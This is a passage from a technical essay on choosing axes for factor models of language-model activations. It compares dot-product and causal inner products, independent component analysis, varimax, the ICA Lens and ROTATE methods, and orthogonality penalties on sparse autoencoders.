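| Factor values are Gaussian | Most children are near average, few are extreme | Doubtful, given sparse features and massive activations | Rare spikes can determine an axis |
| Factors have distinct timescales (fixed form only) | Not assumed, since each child's values are constant | Supported for slow and fast groups, untested for single directions | Factors with the same timescale can still rotate |
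| Sampling every subject is affordable | 2,898 children | Impractical for 100 million activations | The analyst has to work from covariances or use a faster algorithm |

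## Choosing the inner product that defines orthogonality

The growth study's inner product is an integral over age that gives every month equal weight and combines values that are all in the same unit. Measuring age in years instead of months multiplies every inner product by the same constant, so orthogonal curves stay orthogonal. For activations, the usual choice is the dot product, which gives every coordinate equal weight, but the factor model does not require this choice.

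A general inner product has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The dot product is the case M = I. The vectors u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) have a dot product of zero. Doubling the second coordinate changes them to (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a dot product of −3 and an angle of 127 degrees between them. The inner product of these rescaled vectors is still zero if the second coordinate is given a weight of ¼. Choosing M therefore amounts to choosing the coordinates in which to take a dot product.

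With M in place, the penalty becomes the sum of (λⱼᵀMλₗ)² over all pairs. For any linearly independent columns, even the French and legal directions 60 degrees apart, some M makes them orthogonal with different lengths, and the penalty would then select them. But an analyst would have to know the directions to construct that M. One M needs no such knowledge: within the factor subspace, where Λ is a square matrix, set M = (ΛΛᵀ)⁻¹. Unfortunately,

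(ΛQ)ᵀ(ΛΛᵀ)⁻¹(ΛQ) = QᵀQ = I

for every rotation Q, so the penalty is always zero and selects nothing. A useful M has to come from somewhere other than the factor covariance.

### The rotation symmetry of a transformer

The network itself restricts the choice of inner product. Many transformers apply RMS normalisation before each layer reads the residual stream. This divides the activation x by its root-mean-square value, ‖x‖/√d, and multiplies the result by a learned scale. If the model learns a separate scale for each coordinate, we can first merge those scales into the matrices that follow. A rotation R of activation space leaves ‖x‖ unchanged, so normalising Rx gives the same result as normalising x and then applying R. If we replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, and every matrix W that writes to it with RW, each layer receives the same input as before and the network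 computes the same function.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained model with 200 million parameters. The rotations changed its test loss of about 3.02 nats by much less than training from a different random seed did.

Doubling one coordinate changes ‖x‖ by a factor that depends on the input, and fixed weights cannot compensate for that. The coordinate changes that preserve the network's function therefore also preserve dot products in the residual stream. The same is not true inside an attention head. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a head uses its query and key vectors only through the product qᵀk. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix B and the keys by the inverse transpose of B leaves that product unchanged but can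 change the angles between keys. An orthogonality penalty on key vectors would therefore depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model happens to have.

### Training can still favour the coordinate axes

Although rotation leaves the function unchanged, training may still produce activations that line up with the coordinate axes, in which case the network is said to have a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues found that in a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6. They also treated the coordinates of each activation as a sample and computed its excess kurtosis, which should be about zero if features point in random directions. It was far higher, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly zero.

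Experiments ruled out the normalisation step and limited numerical precision as causes of the extreme values. Models trained with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers performed as well as the original, but their extreme values appeared in the coordinates where the layers computed instead of in the stream. This pointed to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update by that weight's gradient history and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

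Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD, which has no preferred axes but needed about 16 times as many steps. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that keeps its gradient statistics in a rotated basis, which also removes most of the extreme values.

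Extreme values do not show that the axes carry meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They left out tokens whose enormous activations had inflated the effect. The average correlation fell from 0.27 in the original coordinates to 0.25 after a random rotation, and it fell for all 12 pairs of models. Coordinates also matched linguistic features, such as grammaticality and ratings of emotional tone, slightly better before rotation than after. However, the best rotation they could find did far better than the original axes on every comparison. In the Pythia models, the average advantage of the original axes over a random rotation was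 0.003 before training, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end of training.

The network's performance does not seem to depend on the residual stream's coordinate axes. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) inserted a fixed rotation into the middle of small 12-layer models. Across 25 runs, 13 different rotations gave the same quality. When two ordinary models trained from different seeds were aligned by their output directions, the frames in which they held their concepts were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated frames would be. So a residual-stream coordinate is a slightly better guess at a meaningful direction than a random direction is, but a poor substitute for finding the meaningful direction.

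A nonlinear activation function usually acts on each hidden neuron in a layer separately, so a rotation would change the result. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small image autoencoders with activation functions that acted along directions other than the coordinate axes. After training, the activations clustered around those directions instead of the axes.

### Factor analysis and principal components under a change of coordinates

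Factor analysis and principal component analysis respond to changes of coordinates in opposite ways. Suppose an analyst multiplies each coordinate by its own constant, and let the diagonal matrix C hold the constants. The covariance becomes

C(ΛΛᵀ + Ψ)C = (CΛ)(CΛ)ᵀ + CΨC.

CΨC is still diagonal, so the factor model fits exactly as well as before, with each variable's loadings rescaled by the same factor as the variable. Rotating activation space usually makes the noise covariance non-diagonal. If two coordinates have uncorrelated noise with variances of 1 and 3, rotating them by 45 degrees gives both a noise variance of 2 and creates a noise covariance of magnitude 1 between them. A factor model fitted to the rotated data would have to use a factor to explain this covariance, even though it comes entirely from noise.

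In principal component analysis, rotating the data rotates the components in the same way, because the eigenvectors of the rotated covariance are the rotated eigenvectors. Rescaling individual coordinates can change which directions the analysis finds. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, the leading component is at 45 degrees. If we double the second coordinate, find the leading component and convert it back to the original units, it is at 59 degrees.

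An orthogonality penalty based on the dot product makes the factor model depend on the units of measurement. The penalty left a tie in the example of the four tests, but marking vocabulary out of 200 instead of 100 would double its loadings and give the columns of Λ squared lengths of 2.92 and 1. The penalty would then select verbal and mathematical ability as the factors only because the marking scheme changed. Using Ψ⁻¹ as M avoids this, because ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ does not depend on the units.

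| Method | Same result after rescaling coordinates | Same result after rotating activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis, diagonal noise, axes left free | Yes | No |
| The same with a dot-product penalty | No | No |
| The same with a penalty based on Ψ⁻¹ | Yes | No |
| Factor analysis, equal noise in all coordinates, dot-product penalty | No | Yes |
| Principal component analysis | No | Yes |

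Factor analysis with diagonal noise suits test scores, where each variable has its own units and measurement error. It may also suit a layer's hidden neurons. For the residual stream, principal component analysis or a factor model with equal noise variances matches the network's symmetry better.

Extreme coordinates complicate this advice because they can dominate the principal components. A factor model with diagonal noise can instead assign a coordinate's private variance to Ψ and keep it out of the factors, but this helps only if the extreme values are unrelated to the other coordinates. An analyst who wants diagonal noise can fit the model in the original coordinates and again after each of several random rotations, then rotate the fitted subspaces back and compare them. If they differ, the choice of coordinates affects the result.

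### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed taking M from the model's output vocabulary. A language model has an output vector γ(y) for each token y. Its score for y, called a logit, is hᵀγ(y), where h is the final activation, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For any invertible A, replacing every γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β and h by A⁻ᵀh adds the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The predictions therefore do not determine the angles between output vectors, and the indeterminacy at this point in the network is much larger than a rotation.

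To remove this indeterminacy, Park and colleagues use the meanings of concepts to choose the inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable because all four combinations exist, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not. A causal inner product makes the directions of every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

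Finding one takes a further assumption: for a token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a random word is French should say little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. If there are also enough mutually separable concepts to span the space, the possible choices of M narrow to a family with d free parameters. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among these, and use the simplest member:

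M = Cov(γ)⁻¹,

the inverse covariance of the output vectors. Under the change of coordinates above, Cov(γ) becomes A Cov(γ)Aᵀ, and the inner products between concept directions stay the same.

This M applies to differences between output vectors. Loadings are directions in which activations move, and their matching matrix is Cov(γ) rather than its inverse. Moving the final activation along u changes the logit of token y by uᵀγ(y), so uᵀCov(γ)v is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the logit changes that u and v produce. Two activation directions are orthogonal under this inner product when their effects on the logits are uncorrelated, which is easier to justify than orthogonality in arbitrary coordinates.

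Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb endings, gender and pairs of languages. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, had larger inner products. Adding the male-to-female direction to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. The plain dot product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product did. *When Language Representations Interact* reports that 28 contrasts between languages were largely separable under the causal inner product in three multilingual models.

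Near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself, because in 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaMA-2's activations, two random directions typically lie within about a degree of a right angle. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) criticise later work on the geometry of categories and hierarchies for this reason. They also found that random, untrained output vectors show the same geometry once whitening has equalised their variances. The larger inner products between related concepts, and the contrast with the dot product in Gemma, are harder to explain this way.

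Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal geometry helps transfer concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, it beat a plain alignment in 50.3 percent of cases. A control with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat the plain alignment in 51.0 percent, so the eigenvectors of Cov(γ) gave no measurable benefit. However, the method multiplied concept vectors by the inverse square root of the covariance. If those vectors came from activations, as in most of the paper's analyses, they should be multiplied by the square root itself under the theory of Park and colleagues.

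Another of their findings fits the theory better. Concept directions in activations tended to align with the low-variance directions of the output vectors, while differences between output vectors tended to align with the high-variance ones. Park and colleagues obtain an activation direction by multiplying an output difference by Cov(γ)⁻¹, which amplifies its low-variance components.

### The atomic inner product

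Park and colleagues did not study intermediate layers. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, define an inner product for activations at any layer. They suppose that activations are sparse sums of basic directions, called atoms, and require the atoms to be orthogonal and equally long. If D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, this gives

M = c²(DDᵀ)⁻¹,

where c is the common length.

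The definition is circular as a way to find directions, because M depends on the atoms. With as many atoms as dimensions, it also has the same rotation problem as above. DQ gives the same M as D, so every rotation of the atoms is equally orthogonal. With more atoms than dimensions, the atoms can only be approximately orthogonal, and identifying them requires sparsity.

As evidence for their inner product, Hu and colleagues report that the angles between activations, in models from several families, centre away from 90 degrees under the dot product but at 90 degrees under theirs. An offset shared by all activations would cause such a shift, and subtracting the mean would remove it, so this result is only weak evidence for their particular inner product. They also trained sparse autoencoders on three models and explained 99.9 percent of the variance, but that depended on making the autoencoders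 large enough for the amount of data, so it is weak evidence about which inner product is right.

Hu and colleagues justify their starting point by arguing that, because any invertible A can be applied at the output, the same is true of all hidden activations. This does not hold when there is RMS normalisation between the layers, because only rotations, with or without a uniform rescaling, pass through the normalisation.

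### The case for the plain dot product

That restriction is the best argument for using the dot product in the residual stream. Up to a constant factor, the dot product is the only fixed inner product that every rotation preserves, and the network uses Euclidean length whenever it normalises an activation. The dot product also doesn't have to be estimated. But rotational symmetry alone doesn't rule out Cov(γ), because that matrix rotates along with the activations.

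The stronger objection to Cov(γ) is that it describes only the output. Oskin found that attention layers at every depth wrote in directions 75 to 96 degrees from the final prediction. A direction that matters to later layers but hardly moves the logits would have almost no length under Cov(γ), and would count as nearly orthogonal to everything. The eigenvalues of Cov(γ) are also very uneven. In the models that Acharya and colleagues list, the largest is 2,600 to 284,000 times the smallest, so a few directions would dominate the penalty. Cov(γ) is a reasonable choice near the last layer, and one penalty for sparse autoencoders builds on the causal inner product, but the dot product is the safer default in the middle of the network.

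A network also doesn't need orthogonal directions to keep its features apart. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear probes can read overlapping features perfectly if each probe is perpendicular to the other features' directions. If French text is at (2, 0) and legal text is at (0.5, 0.87), the probe (0.5, −0.29) recovers only the French factor and the probe (0, 1.15) recovers only the legal factor. Later layers could read the two factors the same way, whatever the angle between them, so neither the dot product nor any other inner product gives us a reason to expect the true directions to be orthogonal.

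## Fixing the rotation by non-Gaussianity or sparse loadings

The data can determine the factor axes without any assumption about the angles between directions if the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. Another approach is to assume, as Thurstone did, that each factor affects only a few of the measured variables. For the residual stream, the assumption about the factors' distribution is easier to defend, because rotating activation space changes the loadings but not the factor values. A pattern in the factor values therefore does not depend on arbitrary coordinates.

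### Why only Gaussian factors rotate freely

Two independent Gaussian factors with variance one have a joint density proportional to

exp(−z₁²/2) · exp(−z₂²/2) = exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

If two factors are independent Gaussians with equal variance, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of their values is therefore a round cloud, and every pair of perpendicular axes describes it equally well.

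Suppose instead that each factor has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With variance one, the joint density is proportional to

exp(−√2(|z₁| + |z₂|)).

Three units from the origin, this density is 5.8 times as high on an axis as halfway between the axes, so the data points extend farther along the axes. A model with rotated axes gives the data a lower likelihood, and the difference in log-likelihood grows with the number of samples. An orthogonality penalty imposes the same preference regardless of the number of samples.

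Rohe and Zeng trace the general result to an 1860 theorem by James Clerk Maxwell. If independent factors have the same joint distribution after every rotation, they must be Gaussian. Anderson and Rubin's result that the data cannot fix the rotation therefore holds when the factors are Gaussian or the analyst uses only covariances.

### Recovering two mixed sources

Excess kurtosis gives a simple way to find the arms. For a variable with mean zero and variance one, it is the average fourth power minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution. Take two independent sources z₁ and z₂ with excess kurtosis 3, so that each has an average fourth power of 6, and mix them at 45 degrees:

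y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The odd terms average to zero, which leaves

E[y₁⁴] = (E[z₁⁴] + 6E[z₁²]E[z₂²] + E[z₂⁴])/4 = (6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4.5.

The excess kurtosis of y₁ is therefore 1.5, and the same calculation gives 1.5 for y₂. The two mixtures are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix does not show that they are mixed. But they are not independent, because the average of y₁²y₂² is 2.5, and it would be 1 if they were.

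At an angle θ from the sources, each axis has excess kurtosis 3(1 − ½ sin² 2θ). The kurtosis falls from 3 at 0 degrees to 2.63 at 15 degrees, 1.88 at 30 degrees and 1.5 at 45 degrees. Rotating the axes to maximize kurtosis therefore recovers the sources.

With more sources, the mixture looks even more Gaussian. If k independent sources all have excess kurtosis κ, a mixture with weights a₁, …, aₖ, whose squares sum to one, has excess kurtosis κ(a₁⁴ + … + aₖ⁴). A random direction among 2,304 sources with κ = 3 would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.004, so it can look Gaussian even though every source is far from Gaussian.

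### The theorem and whitening

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for axes along which the data are independent, usually by making them as non-Gaussian as possible. Pierre Comon published the theorem behind it in 1994. It concerns the factor model without noise, x = Λz, and has two conditions:

- The factors are independent, and at most one is Gaussian.
- The columns of Λ are linearly independent, so there are no more factors than coordinates.

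With factors of variance one, the data then determine Λ up to the order and signs of its columns.

If every factor has positive excess kurtosis, the total excess kurtosis over all axes is highest when each axis carries exactly one factor. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight of factor j on axis i after a rotation, and let κⱼ be the excess kurtosis of factor j. The total is the sum of κⱼaᵢⱼ⁴ over all i and j. For each factor, the squares aᵢⱼ² sum to one, so the fourth powers sum to less than one unless a single weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero.

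ICA first whitens the data by subtracting the mean and applying a linear map that makes the covariance matrix the identity, which reduces the problem to finding a rotation. The factor directions are then at right angles, because whitening uses the inner product M = (ΛΛᵀ)⁻¹ from the previous section. The orthogonality penalty can't choose among rotations under this inner product, but ICA can, because it uses information beyond covariances.

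Undoing the whitening restores the original angles. If the French and legal factors are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA finds their true directions, which are 60 degrees apart, and the probes from the previous section that measure each factor separately. ICA's directions therefore need not be orthogonal in activation space, even though it uses an orthogonal matrix internally. As with timescales, adding a dot-product penalty would move these directions away from the true ones.

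ICA returns a set of axes even when the factors are dependent, but the theorem no longer guarantees that these axes are the factors. Superposition also violates the second condition, because a network with more features than dimensions has more feature directions than ICA can return.

### Varimax

Psychologists were using a closely related method decades before ICA had a name. The psychologist Henry Kaiser introduced varimax in 1958 to automate Thurstone's search for simple structure. Given an n × k matrix U, it chooses the rotation R that maximises

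v(R) = Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ²)² ], where Y = UR.

The bracket is the variance of the squared entries in column j, which is large when the column has a few big entries and many small ones. If the columns of U are orthonormal, as they are in principal component analysis, the second term does not change under rotation, so varimax maximises the sum of fourth powers. For centred columns, this is the same as maximising total kurtosis.

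Users of Kaiser's varimax usually rotated the loadings. Rohe and Zeng also apply it to the factor scores, which have one row per observation. They assume that the rows are independent draws from one distribution, and that the factors within a row are independent, with variance one and positive excess kurtosis. Under these assumptions, the rotation that maximises the expected varimax criterion recovers the true factors up to order and sign. Their main theorem allows noise and shows that the error in every row goes to zero as the numbers of observations and variables grow together. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) makes the same assumptions about the factors but finds the rotation matrix one row at a time.

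Sparse factors meet the kurtosis condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has positive excess kurtosis. An on–off factor meets the condition if it is on less than about 21 percent of the time, and one that is on for one token in a thousand has an excess kurtosis of about 995.

Independence is harder to satisfy. In a standard topic model, each document's topic shares add up to one, so a larger share of one topic means less of the others. Language features are also dependent, since a French passage is rarely also German. Rohe and Zeng show that varimax can still work when each observation belongs to exactly one group, if the analyst does not centre the data. With one group per observation, no row has two nonzero entries, so the columns are orthogonal without centring. Activations probably mix exclusive features such as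 languages with features that combine freely, and neither version of the theorem covers that mixture.

Thurstone plotted the factors in pairs and looked for streaks. He wrote that a plot with points spread evenly in a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". In Rohe and Zeng's analysis of 300,000 New York Times articles, the principal components had clear streaks that were not aligned with the axes, and varimax rotated them into line.

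Han and Zhang (2022) prove in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* that, with k factors, varimax fails when the number of samples N is below the order of k², and succeeds slightly above it if the kurtosis is not close to the Gaussian value. A whitened sample has a squared length of about k, so its projection onto an axis pointing straight at it is about √k. This adds about k²/N to the kurtosis along that axis. When N is small relative to k², pointing axes at individual samples raises the kurtosis more than aligning them with the factors does.

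### From word embeddings to ICA Lens

Researchers first tried ICA on word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira published such an analysis in 2023. In 2024, Musil and Mareček tested the axes ICA produces with an automated word intruder test, which involves picking out the word that does not belong among words that score highly on an axis.

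In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) extended the method to context-dependent activations. They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million residual-stream activations per layer. They also fitted it to the models' token embeddings, where the results resembled those of the earlier work. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" both scored highly on an axis labelled "Royal", and "queen" also scored highly on axes for women and for the letter Q.

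Standard ICA software often fails on activations, partly because of massive activations. The coordinate in the earlier example, which spikes once in every 1,000 tokens, has an excess kurtosis of about 820, so the search would be drawn to it whatever it meant. Liu and Han made three changes:

- They scaled every activation to length one before centring and whitening.
- The usual algorithm, FastICA, accepts a fit only when every axis has stopped moving. They also accepted fits in which 95 percent of the axes had stopped, and flagged the rest as unstable.
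- They started with as many axes as coordinates and halved the number whenever a layer still failed.

In GPT-2 Small, with one million activations, 2 of 12 layers passed the usual rule. Scaling raised this to 8, and the 95 percent rule raised it to 10. However, scaling divides all of an activation's factors by the same number, which can make independent factors dependent.

Convergence does not show that the axes are right. With 1,000 activations, the scaled fit met the usual convergence rule in 9 of 12 layers, more layers than with a million. GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates, so k² is about 590,000, and by Han and Zhang's result 1,000 samples would be far too few for varimax. That result is only a guide for FastICA, which as used here maximises a different measure of non-Gaussianity that is less sensitive to extreme values.

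One million activations is more than k² for GPT-2 Small but less than k² for Gemma, which has 2,304 coordinates and therefore a k² of 5.3 million. In a full-width Gemma fit, pointing an axis at one activation of typical length would add about 5.3 to the axis's kurtosis. Liu and Han sampled 47 residual-stream axes from Gemma for labelling, and 41 of them had an excess kurtosis above 5.3, many far above. Most of the sampled axes are therefore unlikely to come from a single token, although repeated text could have a larger effect.

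Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of the ICA axes with that of 32,768 random directions per layer and with that of the directions of public sparse autoencoders. Excess kurtosis was close to zero for the random directions, clearly higher for the autoencoders' directions, and highest for the ICA axes in all three models. The ICA result mainly confirms that the fitting worked, since ICA searches for directions with high kurtosis. The autoencoder result is more informative because autoencoder training does not reward kurtosis directly, although it rewards sparse coefficients.

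Searching for non-Gaussian axes also seems to favour narrow patterns. For each axis, Liu and Han measured how much of the preceding text the model needed to see before the axis became active again. The model needed less text for axes with higher kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. An axis for the word "after" had a kurtosis of 298, one of the highest in the labelled sample, while an axis for accusations of bad behaviour had a kurtosis of only 4.3. This method may therefore determine the axes for broad concepts least firmly.

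### What the annotators saw

Liu and Han sampled 50 converged axes from each model, and expert annotators labelled the side of each axis with the strongest response. They examined high-scoring texts and wrote new prompts to test their labels. For example, advice about when to fight in a video game scored 21.5 on an axis labelled "gaming language", while a sentence with the same structure about not leaving before dinner scored 0.2. The annotators' confidence in their labels was as follows:

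| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 axes, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. The annotators judged that 54 axes were mainly about single words, and that others were about phrases, sentence structure or the subject of the whole text.

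A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing, for each one, prompts that should activate the axis and similar prompts that should not. The expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported.

All 150 directions were ICA axes. Liu and Han used random directions in the kurtosis comparison but report no labels for them, so the figure of 142 has no baseline. Shafran and colleagues' labellers rarely answered "no pattern" even though the likelihood did not determine the axes they were given, which suggests that random directions might also have received many labels. The prompt tests are stronger evidence, because a vague label should fail them. But the second expert knew the original labels, and nobody ran these tests on random directions. The study shows that people can interpret most of the ICA axes, but not how much more interpretable those axes are than the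 axes of an arbitrary rotation.

### Benchmark results

Comparisons on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders, give better evidence that the choice of axes matters. In sparse probing, a classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as world news, from only a few of a method's features. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was consistently more accurate than principal component analysis and roughly matched the public autoencoders. On one Gemma layer, it also beat autoencoders with smaller dictionaries.

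The comparison with principal components is the most relevant to rotation. When both methods keep every component, they describe the same space with different axes, so a classifier using all the features would get the same information from either. A classifier limited to a few features does better with the method whose axes concentrate the information about a concept. In a factor model, an orthogonality penalty selects the principal axes, so this result favours non-Gaussianity over orthogonality as a way to choose directions. Liu and Han did not test a random rotation of the whitened activations, which would have separated the effect of the rotation from that of whitening.

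In the second benchmark, Liu and Han removed the features most associated with one class of texts and measured the effect on classifiers for every class. ICA was more selective than the public autoencoders in affecting the intended class when Liu and Han removed a small or medium number of features, but the autoencoders were equally or more selective when many were removed. Liu and Han caution that this benchmark is sensitive to its settings.

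Most ICA axes had a moderately similar direction in the autoencoder's dictionary, but some had none. Liu has since posted fitted models for a larger network, Qwen 3.5 9B, on Hugging Face.

### Penalties that favour sparse loadings

An analyst can also choose the axes by looking for zeros in Λ. The orthogonality penalty does not do this, because products of opposite sign can cancel. Consider the columns

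λ₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and λ₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1).

Their inner product is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the penalty P is zero. Yet both factors affect all four variables, so the loadings have no simple structure.

Hirose and Terada (2022), in *Sparse and Simple Structure Estimation via Prenet Penalization*, avoid the cancellation by penalising each row separately. Their Prenet penalty is the sum, over all rows i and all pairs of factors j < l, of

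γ|λᵢⱼλᵢₗ| + ½(1 − γ)(λᵢⱼλᵢₗ)²,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. As γ approaches zero, this becomes half the sum of the squared products, which has the same minimum as quartimin, an older rotation criterion. P squares the sum of the products over rows, whereas quartimin sums their squares. For the two columns above, every product is 1 or −1, so each row adds ½(1 + γ) and the total is 2(1 + γ). Turning the factor axes by 45 degrees gives

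(1.41, 0, 1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41, 0, 1.41),

where the Prenet penalty is zero. P is zero before and after the turn, because the columns have equal lengths.

As its weight grows without limit, the Prenet penalty forces each row of the loading matrix to have at most one nonzero entry, which is called perfect simple structure. The columns are then orthogonal, because no variable loads on more than one factor. A penalty on the sum of absolute loadings usually shrinks the whole matrix to zero in the same limit. Hirose and Terada also show that the Prenet limit generalises k-means clustering of the variables, with each variable assigned to one factor.

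Such groups can be meaningful for test scores or genes. Grouping the coordinates of the residual stream would assign each one to a single factor, although individual coordinates carry little meaning. Suppose two equally strong factors lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating activation space by 30 degrees and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged but moves the factors to (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87). The Prenet penalty would then select the new coordinate axes, each 30 degrees from the nearest factor.

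Sparse loadings are easier to justify for the hidden neurons inside a layer than for the residual stream, because the neurons' axes are not arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues found that residual stream coordinates have a slight tendency to carry meaning, but this is a weak basis for assuming that most loadings are zero. It is more plausible that few concepts are present at each token. Sparse autoencoders build this assumption, which is about the factor values rather than the loadings, into their training.

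### ROTATE and sparsity over the vocabulary

Tokens provide an alternative set of coordinates, and these do have meaning. Each direction in the residual stream raises or lowers the logit of every token, and a direction that strongly affects only a few related tokens is easy to describe. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses this idea in ROTATE, a method that splits a single neuron's weights into several directions without running the model on any text.

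For a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a reflected version v with high kurtosis across the tokens' logits. It minimises

1 − cos(v, w) − c · log(1 + K(v)),

where cos(v, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, K(v) is the excess kurtosis and c is a weight. A reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, so only the cosine keeps v related to the neuron. After finding a direction, ROTATE hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. ROTATE therefore does not choose the rotation Q of a factor model. Its kurtosis is an average over tokens in the vocabulary, not over inputs, and no theorem guarantees that the directions are unique.

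Some evidence suggests that this kurtosis is related to meaning. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote a single concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90 percent of random neurons in the same layers in Llama, and 95 percent in OLMo. In another OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training.

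Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each direction, then wrote some sentences that matched the description and some that did not. A direction counted as faithful if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. To test completeness, another model was given texts that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the right description out of five.

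| Directions | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.46–0.71 | 0.49–0.60 |
| From sparse autoencoders | 0.33–0.49 | 0.36–0.49 |
| Random baseline | 0.17–0.25 | 0.20 |

Interventions supported the descriptions. Removing a direction from a neuron's output weights cut the share of that direction's tokens in text decoded from those weights by 87 to 90 percent, while removing a different direction raised that share by 14 to 24 percent. Four runs from different random starting points found similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between matched pairs.

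The random baseline for completeness used directions from other neurons, so it does not test whether directions equally close to w but with ordinary kurtosis would have done as well. Avrahamy and colleagues also tried FastICA, which scored about as low as chance, but they applied it to the embeddings of tokens related to each neuron. That result is therefore little evidence of how ICA would perform on activations.

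Outliers are a problem for ROTATE too. The search often settled on "glitch tokens", which the model rarely saw in training and whose vectors have extreme lengths, so Avrahamy and colleagues excluded known ones in advance. Relying on meaningful coordinates also limits what the method can find. ROTATE is not designed to describe the neurons that adjust the model's confidence or track a token's position without favouring particular words.

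## Adding an orthogonality penalty to a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder usually has many more directions than its activations have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. An orthogonality penalty therefore cannot determine the axes as it does in the factor model. Sparsity mostly determines them, and the penalty adjusts the result. In language models, such penalties have reduced feature absorption, a known fault of sparse autoencoders, and one penalty made some interventions more precise. So far, penalising the angles between directions has not made individual directions measurably easier to interpret.

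### How close to orthogonal 65,536 directions can be

In 1974 Welch found a lower limit on the average squared cosine between n directions in d dimensions. Let the columns of D be the directions, each of length one. The matrix DDᵀ has d eigenvalues, which sum to n because each direction contributes its squared length. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to n/d, which gives n²/d. This sum of squares is also the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself. Removing the n self-pairs and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining pairs gives

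average squared cosine ≥ (n²/d − n)/(n(n − 1)) = (n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

Several of the studies below use 65,536 directions for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream. The lower limit on the average squared cosine is then 63,232/(2,304 × 65,535) = 0.000419, so the root-mean-square cosine cannot fall below 0.0205. For random directions, the average squared cosine is 1/2,304 = 0.000434, and the root-mean-square cosine is 0.0208. Because random directions come within 2 percent of the lowest possible root-mean-square cosine, a low average penalty is little evidence that the learned directions are meaningful.

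The average also barely reflects the pairs that matter most. Suppose every direction has one close neighbour, at a cosine of 0.35. That neighbour adds 0.12 to the direction's total squared cosine, which is already about 28 because there are many other directions. Removing all the close neighbours would lower the average by only about 0.4 percent.

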